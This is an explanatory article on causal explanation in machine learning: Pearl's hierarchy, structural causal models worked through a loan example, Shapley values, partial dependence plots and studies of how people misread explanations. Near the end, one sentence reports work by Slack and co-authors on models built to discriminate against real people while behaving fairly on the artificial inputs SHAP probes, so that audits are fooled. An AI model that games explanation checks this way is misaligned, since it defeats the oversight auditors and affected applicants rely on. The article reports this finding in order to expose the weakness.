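# Causal explanation in machine learning: what an explanation can say about causes, and why experts, managers and regulators ask for it

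## Prediction, cause and the three kinds of causal question

In machine learning, a causal explanation describes a model's output, or the real quantity it predicts, in terms of causes and effects. A machine-learning model is a rule, fitted to past data, that turns measured variables (its features) into an output such as a credit score. The output forecasts an outcome, such as how well a borrower will repay. Fitting brings the outputs as close as possible to past outcomes, and any stable correlation can help, whether or not it is causal. But people who use the model or are affected by it often have causal questions. A rejected applicant may ask what would have changed the score, and a bank that plans to advise its customers needs to know whether following the advice would make them repay more. Much of the work on such questions uses a mathematical framework that the computer scientist Judea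 Pearl and his colleagues developed from the 1990s onward.

A model can predict well without including any causes. Ice cream sales and violent crime both rise in hot weather, so a forecaster could use sales figures to predict crime, but closing ice cream shops would not reduce crime. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) points out that such features can improve the accuracy of a purely predictive model, but that they are useless for what-if questions and make the model more fragile when conditions change.

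In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) built five small artificial worlds in which they knew every cause, fitted a standard predictor in each, and compared how heavily the predictor relied on a feature with whether setting that feature by hand would change the outcome. The two could differ greatly. A feature produced by the outcome was highly predictive, but setting it by hand did not change the outcome. Where a cause worked entirely through another feature, the predictor used that other feature and made almost no use of the cause, even though changing the cause would have had a large effect.

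### Structural causal models and a loan example

Telling such cases apart requires a notation for causes that is separate from the notation for correlations. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give one in their textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (2016). A structural causal model has background variables (the noise), which come from outside the model and are left unexplained, and one equation for each remaining variable, which sets its value from other variables and noise. X is a direct cause of Y if X appears in the equation for Y. Drawing an arrow from every direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph. The graph shows which variables enter each equation but not the equation's form, and people often know no more than that.

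Take a bank whose applicants differ in job tenure T, income I and savings S, and who later earn a repayment index R, where higher is better. Every variable measures distance from the average, so zero is the typical applicant. The equations are:

- T varies from person to person with variance 1
- I = T + U₁, where the noise U₁ has variance 1
- S = 0.5 I + U₂, where the noise U₂ has variance 0.5
- R = T + 2 S + U₃

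The noise terms are independent of one another and of tenure, and all variables are normally distributed. Longer tenure raises income, half of each extra unit of income goes into savings, and tenure and savings both help repayment. The graph is the chain T → I → S → R plus an arrow T → R, so income helps repayment only through savings. The bank has income and savings on file for each applicant, but not tenure.

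This graph contains the three kinds of position that matter for what follows. Tenure is a confounder of income and repayment, a common cause that makes them correlate over and above any effect of income. Savings are a mediator, a variable through which income affects repayment. Repayment is a collider, a common effect of tenure and savings. Holding a collider fixed can create a correlation between causes that are otherwise unrelated. Among applicants with the same income, for example, tenure and savings are unrelated. But among those who also have the same repayment index, people with low savings tend to have long tenure, because something had to make up for the savings they lacked.

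### The bank's best predictor

The guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean of R among applicants who share the same income and savings. By the repayment equation, that mean is E[T | I, S] + 2 S. The bank must therefore estimate tenure from what it has. Savings depend on tenure only through income, so once income is known, savings add no information about tenure, and E[T | I, S] = E[T | I]. The slope of tenure on income is their covariance divided by the variance of income. The covariance is 1 and the variance is 1 + 1 = 2, which makes the slope 0.5, and so

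f = 0.5 I + 2 S.

We can check this using the standard result that regression coefficients are best when the remaining error is uncorrelated with every feature. Here the error is T − 0.5 I + U₃. Its covariance is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 with income and 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 with savings.

The coefficient on savings, 2, matches the repayment equation. With savings held fixed, income has no effect on repayment, and its coefficient of 0.5 reflects only what income indicates about tenure. More data would not remove this coefficient, and the bank would predict worse without it. In one of the artificial worlds of Flaxman and colleagues, the predictor ignored a confounded feature, but only because the confounder was also an input, as tenure is not for the bank.

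### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels.

Association, or seeing, is the lowest of the three. Its expressions have the form P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where X happens to be x. One question of this kind is how well applicants with income i repay. Their average tenure and average savings are both 0.5 i, so their average repayment is 0.5 i + 2 × 0.5 i = 1.5 i.

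Intervention, or doing, has the form P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that someone sets X to x from outside. This replaces the equation for X with X = x and removes every arrow into X from the graph. All other equations stay the same. Under do(I = i), income is independent of tenure, whose average remains zero. Savings still depend on income and average 0.5i, so mean repayment is 2 × 0.5i = i. One more unit of income therefore causes 1.0 more units of repayment, although it is associated with 1.5 more. The difference of 0.5 is due to confounding by tenure.

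The top level is counterfactuals, or imagining. It includes expressions such as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that in fact X was x′ and Y was y′. Interventional questions typically look ahead, as *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes, while counterfactual questions ask how a past case could have gone differently.

Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Suppose the bank had only records of income and savings. The equation S = 0.5 I + U₂ fits them, but so does I = S + noise of variance 1, in which savings produce income, perhaps as investment returns. Both equations generate the same distribution of points. Yet raising income by one unit increases savings by half a unit under the first equation and has no effect on savings under the second.

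Experiments close that gap, but they generally don't settle what would have happened to a particular person under a different treatment. For example, the bank might send a reminder letter to a random half of its borrowers and find that half of each group repays. The letter may have affected nobody, or it may have moved every would-be defaulter to pay and annoyed every would-be payer into defaulting. Both explanations fit the results, but a borrower who received the letter and paid would have paid without it under the first and defaulted under the second. Such ambiguity is common. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates a theorem by Bareinboim and co-authors that the causal models whose lower-level answers settle the higher-level ones form a set of measure zero, so a model picked at random would almost never be one of them.

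Pearl concluded that systems which only fit observed data remain at the level of association, regardless of how complex the network is or what it optimises. A system can get past this limit by running experiments or starting from causal assumptions, either of which adds information that the observations lack. The network that Flaxman and colleagues trained can estimate the effects of interventions from an ordinary table of observations because its training data came from simulated causal models. When several causal models fit a table equally well, the network's ideal answer is an average over them, weighted by the assumptions built into the simulations.

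### Getting from observations to effects

Nobody can assign incomes at random, so the bank would need to work out the effect of income from records. If someone has measured the right confounders Z, the adjustment formula does this:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over all values z.

The textbook chapter *The Effects of Interventions* derives the adjustment formula from the fact that an intervention on X changes neither how common each value of Z is nor how Y responds to X and Z together. The formula takes the relation between X and Y within each group of cases that share a value of Z, then averages over the groups, weighting each by its share of the population. Plain observation instead weights each group by its share of the cases where X = x, P(z | x).

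The weights can reverse a conclusion. In the chapter's invented drug study, 93 per cent of men recover with the drug and 87 per cent without it, while for women the rates are 73 and 69 per cent. But the pooled figures make the drug look harmful, because women were more likely to take it and less likely to recover in general. Adjusting for sex gives recovery rates of 83.2 per cent with the drug and 78.2 per cent without it, a benefit of five percentage points.

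The graph determines which variables belong in Z. The back-door criterion requires that Z contain nothing X affects and that it block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. The loan graph has one such path, I ← T → R, and tenure blocks it. Among applicants with tenure t and income i, mean repayment is t + i. Averaging over tenure leaves i, so raising income by one unit raises mean repayment by 1.0, the same effect as before.

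Adjusting for savings instead would be a mistake, though an understandable one for a bank that has them on file. The real effect runs through savings, so this would remove it and leave the path through tenure open. The result would be 0.5, the income coefficient in the bank's score.

Without tenure on file, the bank cannot use back-door adjustment, but this graph allows another approach, which Pearl calls the front-door method. Income raises savings by 0.5 per unit, and nothing confounds that relation. Savings raise repayment by 2 per unit, which the bank can estimate from past loans by holding income fixed. Multiplying the two gives income's effect on repayment, 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The effect is therefore identifiable, meaning that it can in principle be computed from the available data and the causal assumptions. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If income also affected repayment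 by some route other than savings, the product would be wrong.

### Three steps to a counterfactual

Population averages are generally not enough to answer a question about one person. *Causal Inference in Statistics* sets out a three-step procedure of abduction, action and prediction. For example, a borrower of average tenure might have income, savings and repayment all one unit below average (T = 0 and I = S = R = −1). What would this person's repayment have been with an average income?

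1. Infer the noise from the facts. The equations give U₁ = −1, U₂ = −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and U₃ = −1 − 0 + 2 = 1. This person saves less than others on the same income and repays better than tenure and savings would suggest.
2. Change the variable. Delete the income equation and write I = 0.
3. Recompute everything downstream with the same noise. Savings become −0.5, and repayment becomes 0 + 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0.

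Repayment would have been 0 instead of −1. The procedure assumes that the noise terms, which represent the person's own peculiarities, would have stayed the same under the change. If some of the facts are missing, as tenure is for the bank, the first step gives a probability distribution over the noise values, and the answer is an average over that distribution. In a linear model like this one, an extra unit of income raises repayment by the same amount for everybody, so the bank could get the difference right without knowing the person's tenure. In models with interactions or thresholds, the gain can differ from person to person, so the bank could not rely on this.

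### One more unit of income

The score is also a variable with causes. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, separates the predictive model f from the causal model of the world. Adding f to the loan graph, with arrows into it from income and savings, shows both models in one picture. "The effect of one more unit of income" then has three correct values, and a purely observational difference gives a fourth number.

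| Question | What moves along with income | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the score rise if savings stay fixed? | Nothing | 0.5 |
| How much does the score rise if savings respond? | Savings, by 0.5 | 1.5 |
| How much does real repayment rise? | Savings, by 0.5 | 1.0 |
| How much better do people with one more unit of income repay? | Savings by 0.5 and tenure by 0.5, on average | 1.5 |

The two values of 1.5 agree partly because the score equals mean repayment among applicants with the same income and savings, so its average at each income level matches the repayment that the bank observes there. The agreement also depends on nothing confounding income with the score. This holds because the score depends only on income and savings, and income is the only measured cause of savings. If an employer gave all of the bank's customers a raise of one unit, their scores would rise by 1.5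 but their actual repayment would rise by only 1.0, so a bank that based its lending on the new scores would overestimate repayment.

The best number to give depends on the question. An engineer checking the formula needs 0.5, an applicant who wonders what a raise would do to the score needs 1.5, and a bank considering whether higher incomes would reduce its losses needs 1.0. Calling a feature "important" does not specify which question is meant. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes features that correlate with an outcome, add information to other variables, improve predictions, change a fitted function or have a causal effect, and a feature can do one of these without doing another. Anyone who offers an explanation therefore has to state whether it concerns the score or the outcome, and what else can change when the feature changes.

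### Shapley values

The most popular explanations of single outputs make no such statement on their face. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the players. Lundberg and Lee, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), made them the basis of SHAP, a widely used method in which the features are the players and the output is what they share. Let v(K) be the average output when only the features in the set K are known, and let n be the number of features. The share of feature i is

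φᵢ = Σ [ |K|! (n − |K| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(K ∪ {i}) − v(K) ], summed over all sets K that leave out i.

φᵢ is the change in expected output when feature i becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. These shares add up to the difference between this output and the average output. They depend heavily on whether one fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, by correlation with them, or by the effect of setting them. The borrower above has a score of 0.5 × (−1) + 2 × (−1) = −2.5. Under the simplest choice, which disregards the known features, income accounts for −0.5 of that score and savings for −2. These are shares of the score, not rates of change, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that published applied papers have treated φᵢ as the amount by which the prediction would change if the feature rose by one unit.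 For this borrower, that would mean one more unit of income lowers the score by 0.5, when in fact it raises the score by 0.5 with savings fixed and by 1.5 if savings respond.

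## What domain experts and managers want from an explanation

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) reviews about 400 publications on explaining machine-learning models and sorts their aims into nine goals. One goal is causality, which means finding causal relations among the variables in the data. The paper names three audiences for it: domain experts such as doctors; managers and board members; and regulators, whose interest rests partly on legal duties. The list omits people affected by a model's decisions, although a rejected loan applicant who wonders what to change has a causal question too.

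Few researchers had stated causality as a goal. The survey's table lists 7 publications with that goal, compared with about 50 for reusing a model on other problems and more than 100 for getting information about the problem at hand. Only privacy has fewer, with one.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also caution that a model learns only correlations from its training data, and that establishing a cause takes a good deal of prior knowledge. They still think an explanation can suggest a causal link to test, or support a link found by other means, because causes usually come with correlations. That support is weaker than it sounds, since a confounder can produce the same correlation and can also hide a real effect. In the loan example, if each unit of tenure lowered repayment by two units instead of raising it by one, people with higher incomes would repay no better on average than anyone else,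 even though income would still raise repayment by 1.0 per unit.

### Hypotheses and checks for domain experts

Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) reviewed 51 papers for *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* and found that some researchers treat explanations as a way for scientists to pick out experiments worth running. Carloni and his co-authors prefer the reverse, building explanations on causal concepts from the start.

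The bank's score shows why the experiments are necessary. If an analyst treated its two coefficients as hypotheses, an experiment would confirm the one about savings and refute the one about income.

Experts also use explanations to check whether a model relies on sensible factors. In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, the philosopher Buijsman describes a 2015 case in which Caruana and co-authors examined a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, and the better treatment lowered their death rate in the data.

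Buijsman calls the extra care a confounder, but in the terms used for the loan example it is a mediator, because asthma leads to intensive care, which lowers the risk. The model may have picked up a real effect of having asthma in hospitals that work this way. But a doctor deciding who needs intensive care wants to know the risk without it, and a hospital that sent asthma patients home because of their low scores would remove the treatment that made the scores low. Someone with medical knowledge can spot the problem once an explanation shows the role of asthma. Accuracy figures alone would not reveal it, because the predictions stay correct as long as hospitals treat patients as before.

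### Can a predictive model explain a phenomenon?

Philosophers of science disagree about whether an accurate predictive model can go beyond hypotheses and explain why something happens. López-Rubio and Ratti doubt it, arguing that in molecular biology, pursuing the best predictive performance rules out a full account of the mechanism. Sullivan argues that scientists can learn more than predictions from a model whose inner workings nobody can follow, provided that independent scientific evidence ties the model to the phenomenon. Räz and Beisbart have criticised Sullivan's view at length, and Buijsman agrees with them.

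Buijsman adopts the philosopher James Woodward's standard, under which an explanation needs the actual values of the variables and a general rule that covers what would have happened under other conditions. He applies it to Meskhidze's example of PkANN, a machine-learning model that predicts how matter is distributed across the universe on large scales. PkANN learned from physics simulations and reproduces their results to within 1 per cent with much less computing. Meskhidze accepts that it cannot explain why similar patterns arise across many possible universes. But she argues that it can help explain why matter in our universe is distributed as it is, by identifying the relevant physical parameters. Buijsman replies that the general rule comes from the physics in the simulations, and that PkANN only makes the values quicker to find.

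The loan example supports Buijsman on this point. The bank's score predicts as well as income and savings allow, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a rule about how the world works. Independent evidence could show which coefficient to trust, but the explanation would then come from that evidence, not from the score.

Buijsman does think machine learning can produce scientific explanations when researchers build the models for causal inference. One such method, double machine learning, fits one model to predict the treatment (the variable whose effect researchers want to estimate) from the confounders, and another to predict the outcome from the same confounders. It then measures how the unpredicted part of the outcome varies with the unpredicted part of the treatment. If savings is the treatment, repayment the outcome and income the confounder, the unpredicted part of savings is U₂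 and the unpredicted part of repayment is 2 U₂ plus unrelated noise, so the slope is 2, the true effect.

Buijsman's example is a study of oil-spill dispersants by Cao and co-authors. They drew a causal graph and used double machine learning to estimate the strength of the effects in it. Dispersants made cells in the water more abundant and productive, which sped up the breakdown of the oil, but they had the opposite effect in water with little salt. This is an explanation by Woodward's standard, but the researchers had to supply the graph.

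Buijsman describes a slower route for ordinary predictive models. Researchers have begun to extract small sets of structural equations from trained networks, and he regards each set as a candidate explanation that still needs testing by intervention. Equations that faithfully described the pneumonia model would still show asthma lowering the risk of death. He also cites a climate model that violates the conservation of energy, and equations extracted from it would violate it too.

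### Which lever to pull

Managers tend to read an explanation as a list of things they could change. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, a worked example by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in the documentation for the Shapley-value software SHAP, shows how this goes wrong. They simulated 10,000 subscribers, so they knew every true effect, and trained a standard model to predict subscription renewals from eight features. SHAP ranked the customer's discount, advertising spend and number of bugs reported as the three most important features.

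In the simulation, customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. This is because customers who need the product use it more, so they encounter and report more bugs, and they also renew more often. Reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes renewal slightly less likely. A manager would probably find the correlation odd, since people don't expect bugs to make customers renew.

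The result for advertising is more dangerous because it looks reasonable. Predicted renewals rose with advertising spend, but in the simulation the spend has no effect on renewals. The company advertised more to heavy users and to customers with a recent product upgrade, and both usage and upgrades increase renewals. Because the training method favours simple models, the model used advertising spend as a single proxy for both. A manager who raised the advertising budget on this evidence would have wasted the money. Both confounders were in the data, so double machine learning could correct the mistake, and it found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).

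The effect of discounts was harder to estimate. Salespeople gave larger discounts to customers who seemed less interested, so discounts were associated with customers leaving, although their true effect on renewal was small and positive. Because the company had no measure of how much each customer needed the product, double machine learning still returned a large negative effect, even with all seven other features as controls. In such a case, Dillon and colleagues recommend an experiment or some other source of randomness, such as an email that nudges a random group of customers towards the treatment.

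The predictive model got the effect of one feature, the state of the regional economy, about right because nothing else in the simulation was related to it. Managers can seldom assume such independence for the things they control unless the company has varied them at random.

Dillon and colleagues also advise that controlling for a related feature is generally safer when analysts cannot tell whether it is a confounder or a consequence. They argue that wrongly controlling for a feature tends to hide real effects, while failing to control for one tends to produce effects that do not exist. In the loan example, however, controlling for savings underestimates the effect of income on repayment by as much as leaving savings out overestimates it. The choice of controls also matters in real data. *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (2025) reports that double machine learning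 gave the correct sign of a causal effect in a retail dataset when it included several confounders.

### Whom to act on

A manager who has settled on a lever, such as a special offer, still has to decide who should get it. Many companies rank customers by their predicted risk of leaving and start at the top. What matters for the decision, however, is how much the offer would change each customer's behaviour:

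τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

where Y(1) is the outcome if a customer with features x gets the offer and Y(0) is the outcome without it. An invented phone company shows how far the two rankings can diverge.

| Customers | Leave without the offer | Leave with the offer | Departures prevented per 100 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already decided to switch | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Wavering | 40% | 20% | 20 |
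| Content, but reminded that they could leave | 5% | 10% | −5 |

Ranking by risk would send offers first to people they cannot influence. The American Marketing Association (2019) describes a paper in which Ascarza made this argument with field data from a wireless company. She proposed choosing customers by "lift", how much they respond to a retention effort, instead of by their risk of leaving. The bank would face a similar problem with a scheme that added one unit to each borrower's savings. Repayment would rise by 2 for everybody, so the bank could not use the score to tell who would gain most.

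Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) explain in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that ranking by predicted outcome can still lead to good decisions. A decision is correct as long as the estimated effect falls on the correct side of a threshold. Suppose an offer raises a customer's chance of staying by 2 percentage points, and any increase would make it worthwhile. An estimate of 10 points is off by 8 but leads to the right decision, while an estimate of −1 is off by only 3 and leads to the wrong one. For the same reason, a large set of confounded records can be a better basis for decisions than a small experiment. Estimates from the records are biased but vary less from sample to sample, and the bias doesn't change the decision if it leaves them on the correct side of the threshold.

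Fernández-Loría and Provost give three conditions that favour predicting outcomes instead of effects: outcomes and effects are correlated, outcomes are easier to estimate, and the company needs the predictions only to rank people. In the phone example, if the offer cut everyone's risk of leaving by a quarter, it would prevent 20, 10 and about 1 departures per 100 offers in the three groups, so ranking people by risk would also rank them by the offer's effect.

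A test of the idea used data from Criteo, an advertising platform that had shown an advertisement to a random 85 per cent of nearly 14 million users. One decision tree was trained to predict the advertisement's effect on purchases and similar responses. Another was trained on less than a sixth as much data to predict only who would respond without seeing the advertisement. On users outside both trees' training data, the second tree did at least as well at every level of spending. The features that predicted responses also predicted whom the advertisement would sway, and responses were much easier to predict than effects.

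This result comes from one dataset and one causal method, and Fernández-Loría and Provost expect that, in theory, the causal tree will do better once it has enough data. They also note that outcome models have done poorly in customer retention, where some customers react badly to being approached. A company can run an experiment, as Criteo did, to find out which situation it is in. Even a good ranking does not help a company choose which action to take. The second tree had no data on anyone who had seen the advertisement, so it could not have shown whether a coupon would work better.

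### How readers interpret explanations

The examples so far assume that people read causes into explanations that contain none. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this assumption in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. Counterfactual explanations state which change in a person's features would have produced a different output. People can easily mistake these statements about the model for statements about the world.

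In their first experiment, 93 people advised a friend named Tom who wanted a higher salary. A control group of 30 considered nine factors with no mention of an AI system. A second group of 31 was also told that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 were told the same and also received an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. The factors ranged from plausible causes of a high salary, such as an advanced degree, to likely consequences of one, such as renting a penthouse. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how well each factor went together with salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on it.

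People who saw explanations were more willing to recommend action than either of the other groups (p < .001 for both comparisons). The prediction alone made no detectable difference (p = .74). Compared with seeing only the prediction, seeing explanations did not change how well people thought the factors predicted salary (p = .36), so greater faith in the system's predictive power does not account for the result. The effect was small, with group membership accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in answers (η² = .03). Tešić and Hahn considered the experiment underpowered for an effect of that size. They also measured advice about a fictional friend, which is only a stand-in for what people would do themselves.

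A second experiment with 271 people replicated the result and tested a correction. Half of the participants read a note warning that correlation does not imply causation. For those who saw explanations, the note added that the explanations also described correlations, not what causes a higher salary. The note made these participants less willing to recommend action (p = .01), to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. They remained more willing than the control group, because in this experiment the prediction alone had also shifted people's answers.

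A small distortion of people's beliefs about the world might be acceptable if explanations of this kind reliably helped them understand the model, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Earlier research found that single-value explanations improved understanding and trust. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared them with feature importance scores, explanations that give a range of values, and no explanation, and did not confirm the earlier finding.

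Even people with training seem to misread explanations as causal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* quotes statements from published applied papers that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". This is a claim about the world, and no standard attribution method can support it without strong additional assumptions.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how such mistakes arise. They interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit, and showed them three common kinds of explanation. The participants generally understood the information in an explanation, but when they wanted something it did not contain, they often filled the gap with plausible assumptions without noticing. A typical error is to see that a feature lowered the score and conclude that the applicant should increase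 that feature's value. That would work for the borrower with below-average income, but if having many open loans lowered the score, taking out another would lower it further.

Access to more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that tells users why the explanation they are viewing cannot answer their question, then offers one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, this chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation did not support.

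*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that each explanation come with a written statement of what readers may infer from it. Such a card would address the assumption of stability, which is that the explanation will still hold later. A loan applicant who learns that a higher income would have secured the loan will probably assume that this will still be true once their income has risen, but by then they will be older and may have a different account balance.

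## Changing one model input while the others stay fixed

The bank's score rises by 0.5 when income rises by one unit and savings stay the same. A real raise would usually change savings too, but a loan officer can change only the income field on the application form. In this narrow setting, the model's inputs cause its output, so an explanation can state causal facts about the model even if nobody knows what causes income or savings.

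*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a real feature, such as an applicant's income, from the number entered into the model, though people usually treat the two as one variable. Normally the real income determines the number entered. Setting that number by hand breaks the link without changing the applicant's real income, so their savings don't change either, and the savings input keeps the value it would have had anyway.

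Let K be the set of inputs that someone fixes at chosen values. The other inputs keep the joint distribution they have among all applicants, which gives

E[output | do(X_K = x_K)] = E[f(x_K, X_rest)].

We compute the right-hand side by keeping the chosen values, copying the remaining fields from each past applicant in turn, and averaging the outputs. The copied fields stay correlated with one another because each set comes from one real person, but they have no relation to the chosen values. The conditional expectation E[f(X) | X_K = x_K] instead averages only over applicants who really have the values x_K, and these people tend to differ from the rest in their other features as well.

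The formula's only causal assumption is that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any model by construction. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, likewise distinguishes explaining a machine from explaining the real world. Unmeasured confounding, the main worry in explaining the real world, does not arise for a machine, whose output has no causes apart from its inputs.

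Zhao also shows that the effect of changing a feature depends on whether the other inputs change with it. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are independent random signs, each +1 or −1, and the model's output is X₂. If X₁ has no causal influence on X₂, changing X₁ has no effect on the output. But X₂ could be X₁ multiplied by a third random sign. The data would look the same, with X₁ and X₂ still independent, yet flipping X₁ in the real world would flip X₂ and therefore the output. The formula above gives X₁ no effect in either case. That is correct when only the value entered into the model changes, but in the second case it misses the effect of changing the feature itself.

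### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

In the Shapley formula, using the plain average for v(K) gives marginal Shapley values, and using the conditional expectation gives conditional ones. Lundberg and Lee defined their values with the conditional expectation. It is hard to compute, so they approximated it with the plain average by assuming that the features are independent. Other researchers then looked for closer approximations. Janzing and his co-authors argue that this search was a mistake because the plain average was already the right quantity.

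Their main example has two features that are always equal, both 0 half of the time and both 1 the other half. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores the second feature. When both features are 1, the average outputs are:

| Known features | Conditional v | Marginal v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, learning x₂ first raises the expected output by 1/2, because it reveals x₁. Learning it second adds nothing. The average is 1/4, so x₂ gets 1/4 even though the model doesn't use it. The feature the model does use, x₁, also gets 1/4, so an engineer could not tell from these values which one the model uses. The marginal version gives 0 to x₂ and 1/2 to x₁.

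The Shapley rule that a player who never adds anything receives nothing still holds here, because it applies to v, not to the model f. Under the conditional v, knowing x₂ adds something even though f never uses it.

A loan applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 2 has a score of 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 5. The average score is 0. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, so income gets 0.5 × 2 = 1 and savings get 2 × 2 = 4.

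The conditional values depend on the score we expect when we know only one input. If we know only that income is 2, we expect savings of 1 and a score of 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 3. If we know only that savings are 2, we expect an income of 2, because the variance of savings and their covariance with income are both 1. The expected score is then 5. Income therefore adds 3 if it becomes known first and 0 if it becomes known second, an average of 1.5. Savings add 5 if they become known first and 2 if they become known second, an average of 3.5.

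Rozenfeld (2024) interprets such averages causally in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*. If income causes savings, one can credit income with everything it reveals and savings with only the remainder, so their shares are 3 and 2. If savings cause income, the same rule gives income 0 and savings 5. The conditional values, 1.5 for income and 3.5 for savings, are halfway between these results. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional averaging turns a correlation into an effect in both directions, and calls the method fundamentally flawed. Causal Shapley values avoid this problem by using a stated causal graph.

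Janzing and colleagues also compared marginal and conditional Shapley values on simulated data and on smartphone measurements of human movement. They used linear models and took each input's coefficient times its distance from the average as the correct contribution. Marginal values came closer to it than conditional ones. But in a linear model that contribution is the marginal Shapley value, so the tests show how far apart the two versions can be, not which is right. The case for marginal values therefore rests on the argument about typed inputs, which holds only for someone who wants to know what the machine does with its inputs.

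### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot, which Friedman introduced in 2001, shows how the average output varies with one input. For each value on the horizontal axis, the analyst sets the input to that value for everyone in the data, leaves the other inputs alone and averages the outputs. Each point is therefore the marginal v(K) for a single known feature. For the bank's score, the plots are straight lines, with slope 0.5 for income and 2 for savings. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects on the output, meaning the effects of changing one variable while the others keep their earlier values.

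Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that the formula behind the plot is the same as Pearl's back-door adjustment formula. The adjustment formula averages the mean outcome at given feature values, and a good predictive model estimates exactly that mean. The plot can therefore show a feature's effect on the real outcome if three conditions hold:

- The model predicts well enough for its output to be close to the true mean outcome.
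- None of the other features is an effect of the plotted one.
- The other features block every back-door path between the plotted feature and the outcome.

The bank's plot for savings meets all three conditions. Income is not an effect of savings, and it blocks the path S ← I ← T → R, so the slope of 2 is also the effect of savings on repayment. The plot for income fails the last two conditions, because savings are an effect of income and tenure is missing. Its slope is 0.5, but the effect of income on repayment is 1.0. The two plots look alike, and only the causal graph shows which one also gives the effect on repayment.

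One of Zhao and Hastie's examples uses house prices in 506 areas around Boston. To read the plot for air pollution causally, they assumed that pollution affects none of the other predictors, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that those predictors account for all confounding. In the plot, prices barely changed until the concentration of nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then they fell. They leave open whether pollution caused the fall or whether it was due to remaining confounding.

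An input's direct effect can differ from the overall pattern, as it does for distance to the city's employment centres. In the raw data, houses further out cost more. But with the other predictors fixed, the model's predicted price falls with distance, mainly in areas very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people pay for a short journey to work but that urban districts have drawbacks, such as more crime. They used a variant of the plot with a separate curve for each area, which also shows whether an input matters more in some cases than in others.

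In Zhao and Hastie's analysis of 398 car models, plots from three algorithms all showed a small effect of acceleration on fuel economy, but the trends differed. The plots cannot all be right about how acceleration affects fuel economy, even if each correctly describes its own fitted model.

### Inputs that never occur

Setting inputs separately can produce combinations that no real person has. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make this their main objection to the marginal version of Shapley values in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They describe a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the other two. Fixing the first two and filling in the third from other cases almost always breaks this relation. The model was never trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them are arbitrary extrapolations, yet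 they are used in the explanation.

The loan example also produces inputs of this kind. To find v when we know only that savings are 2, the marginal method combines that value with the incomes of all applicants. About 8 per cent of applicants have an income of −2 or less. Among people with an income of exactly −2, savings average −1 with a standard deviation of 0.71, and only about one in 100,000 has savings of 2 or more.

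Changing one input while the others stay fixed is not a problem for the bank's linear score, because the same formula applies everywhere. A more flexible model could match that formula for every realistic applicant but give a very different score to an unrealistic one with low income and high savings. Its Shapley values would then differ from the linear model's, even though both models would give every real applicant the same score.

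Someone could deliberately exploit the artificial inputs that a popular SHAP method generates. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and co-authors, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on those inputs, so the explanations made the models look fair.

Rozenfeld accepts that some combinations of inputs are impossible, such as a driving licence held by someone under 16, but argues that this is a practical difficulty, caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation, that analysts can often reduce. In Rozenfeld's view, the fault in conditional averaging is conceptual. This argument successfully defends the meaning of the marginal formula, since a model does return an output for a 12-year-old with a licence, but it is less help to an applicant whose explanation depends on such outputs.

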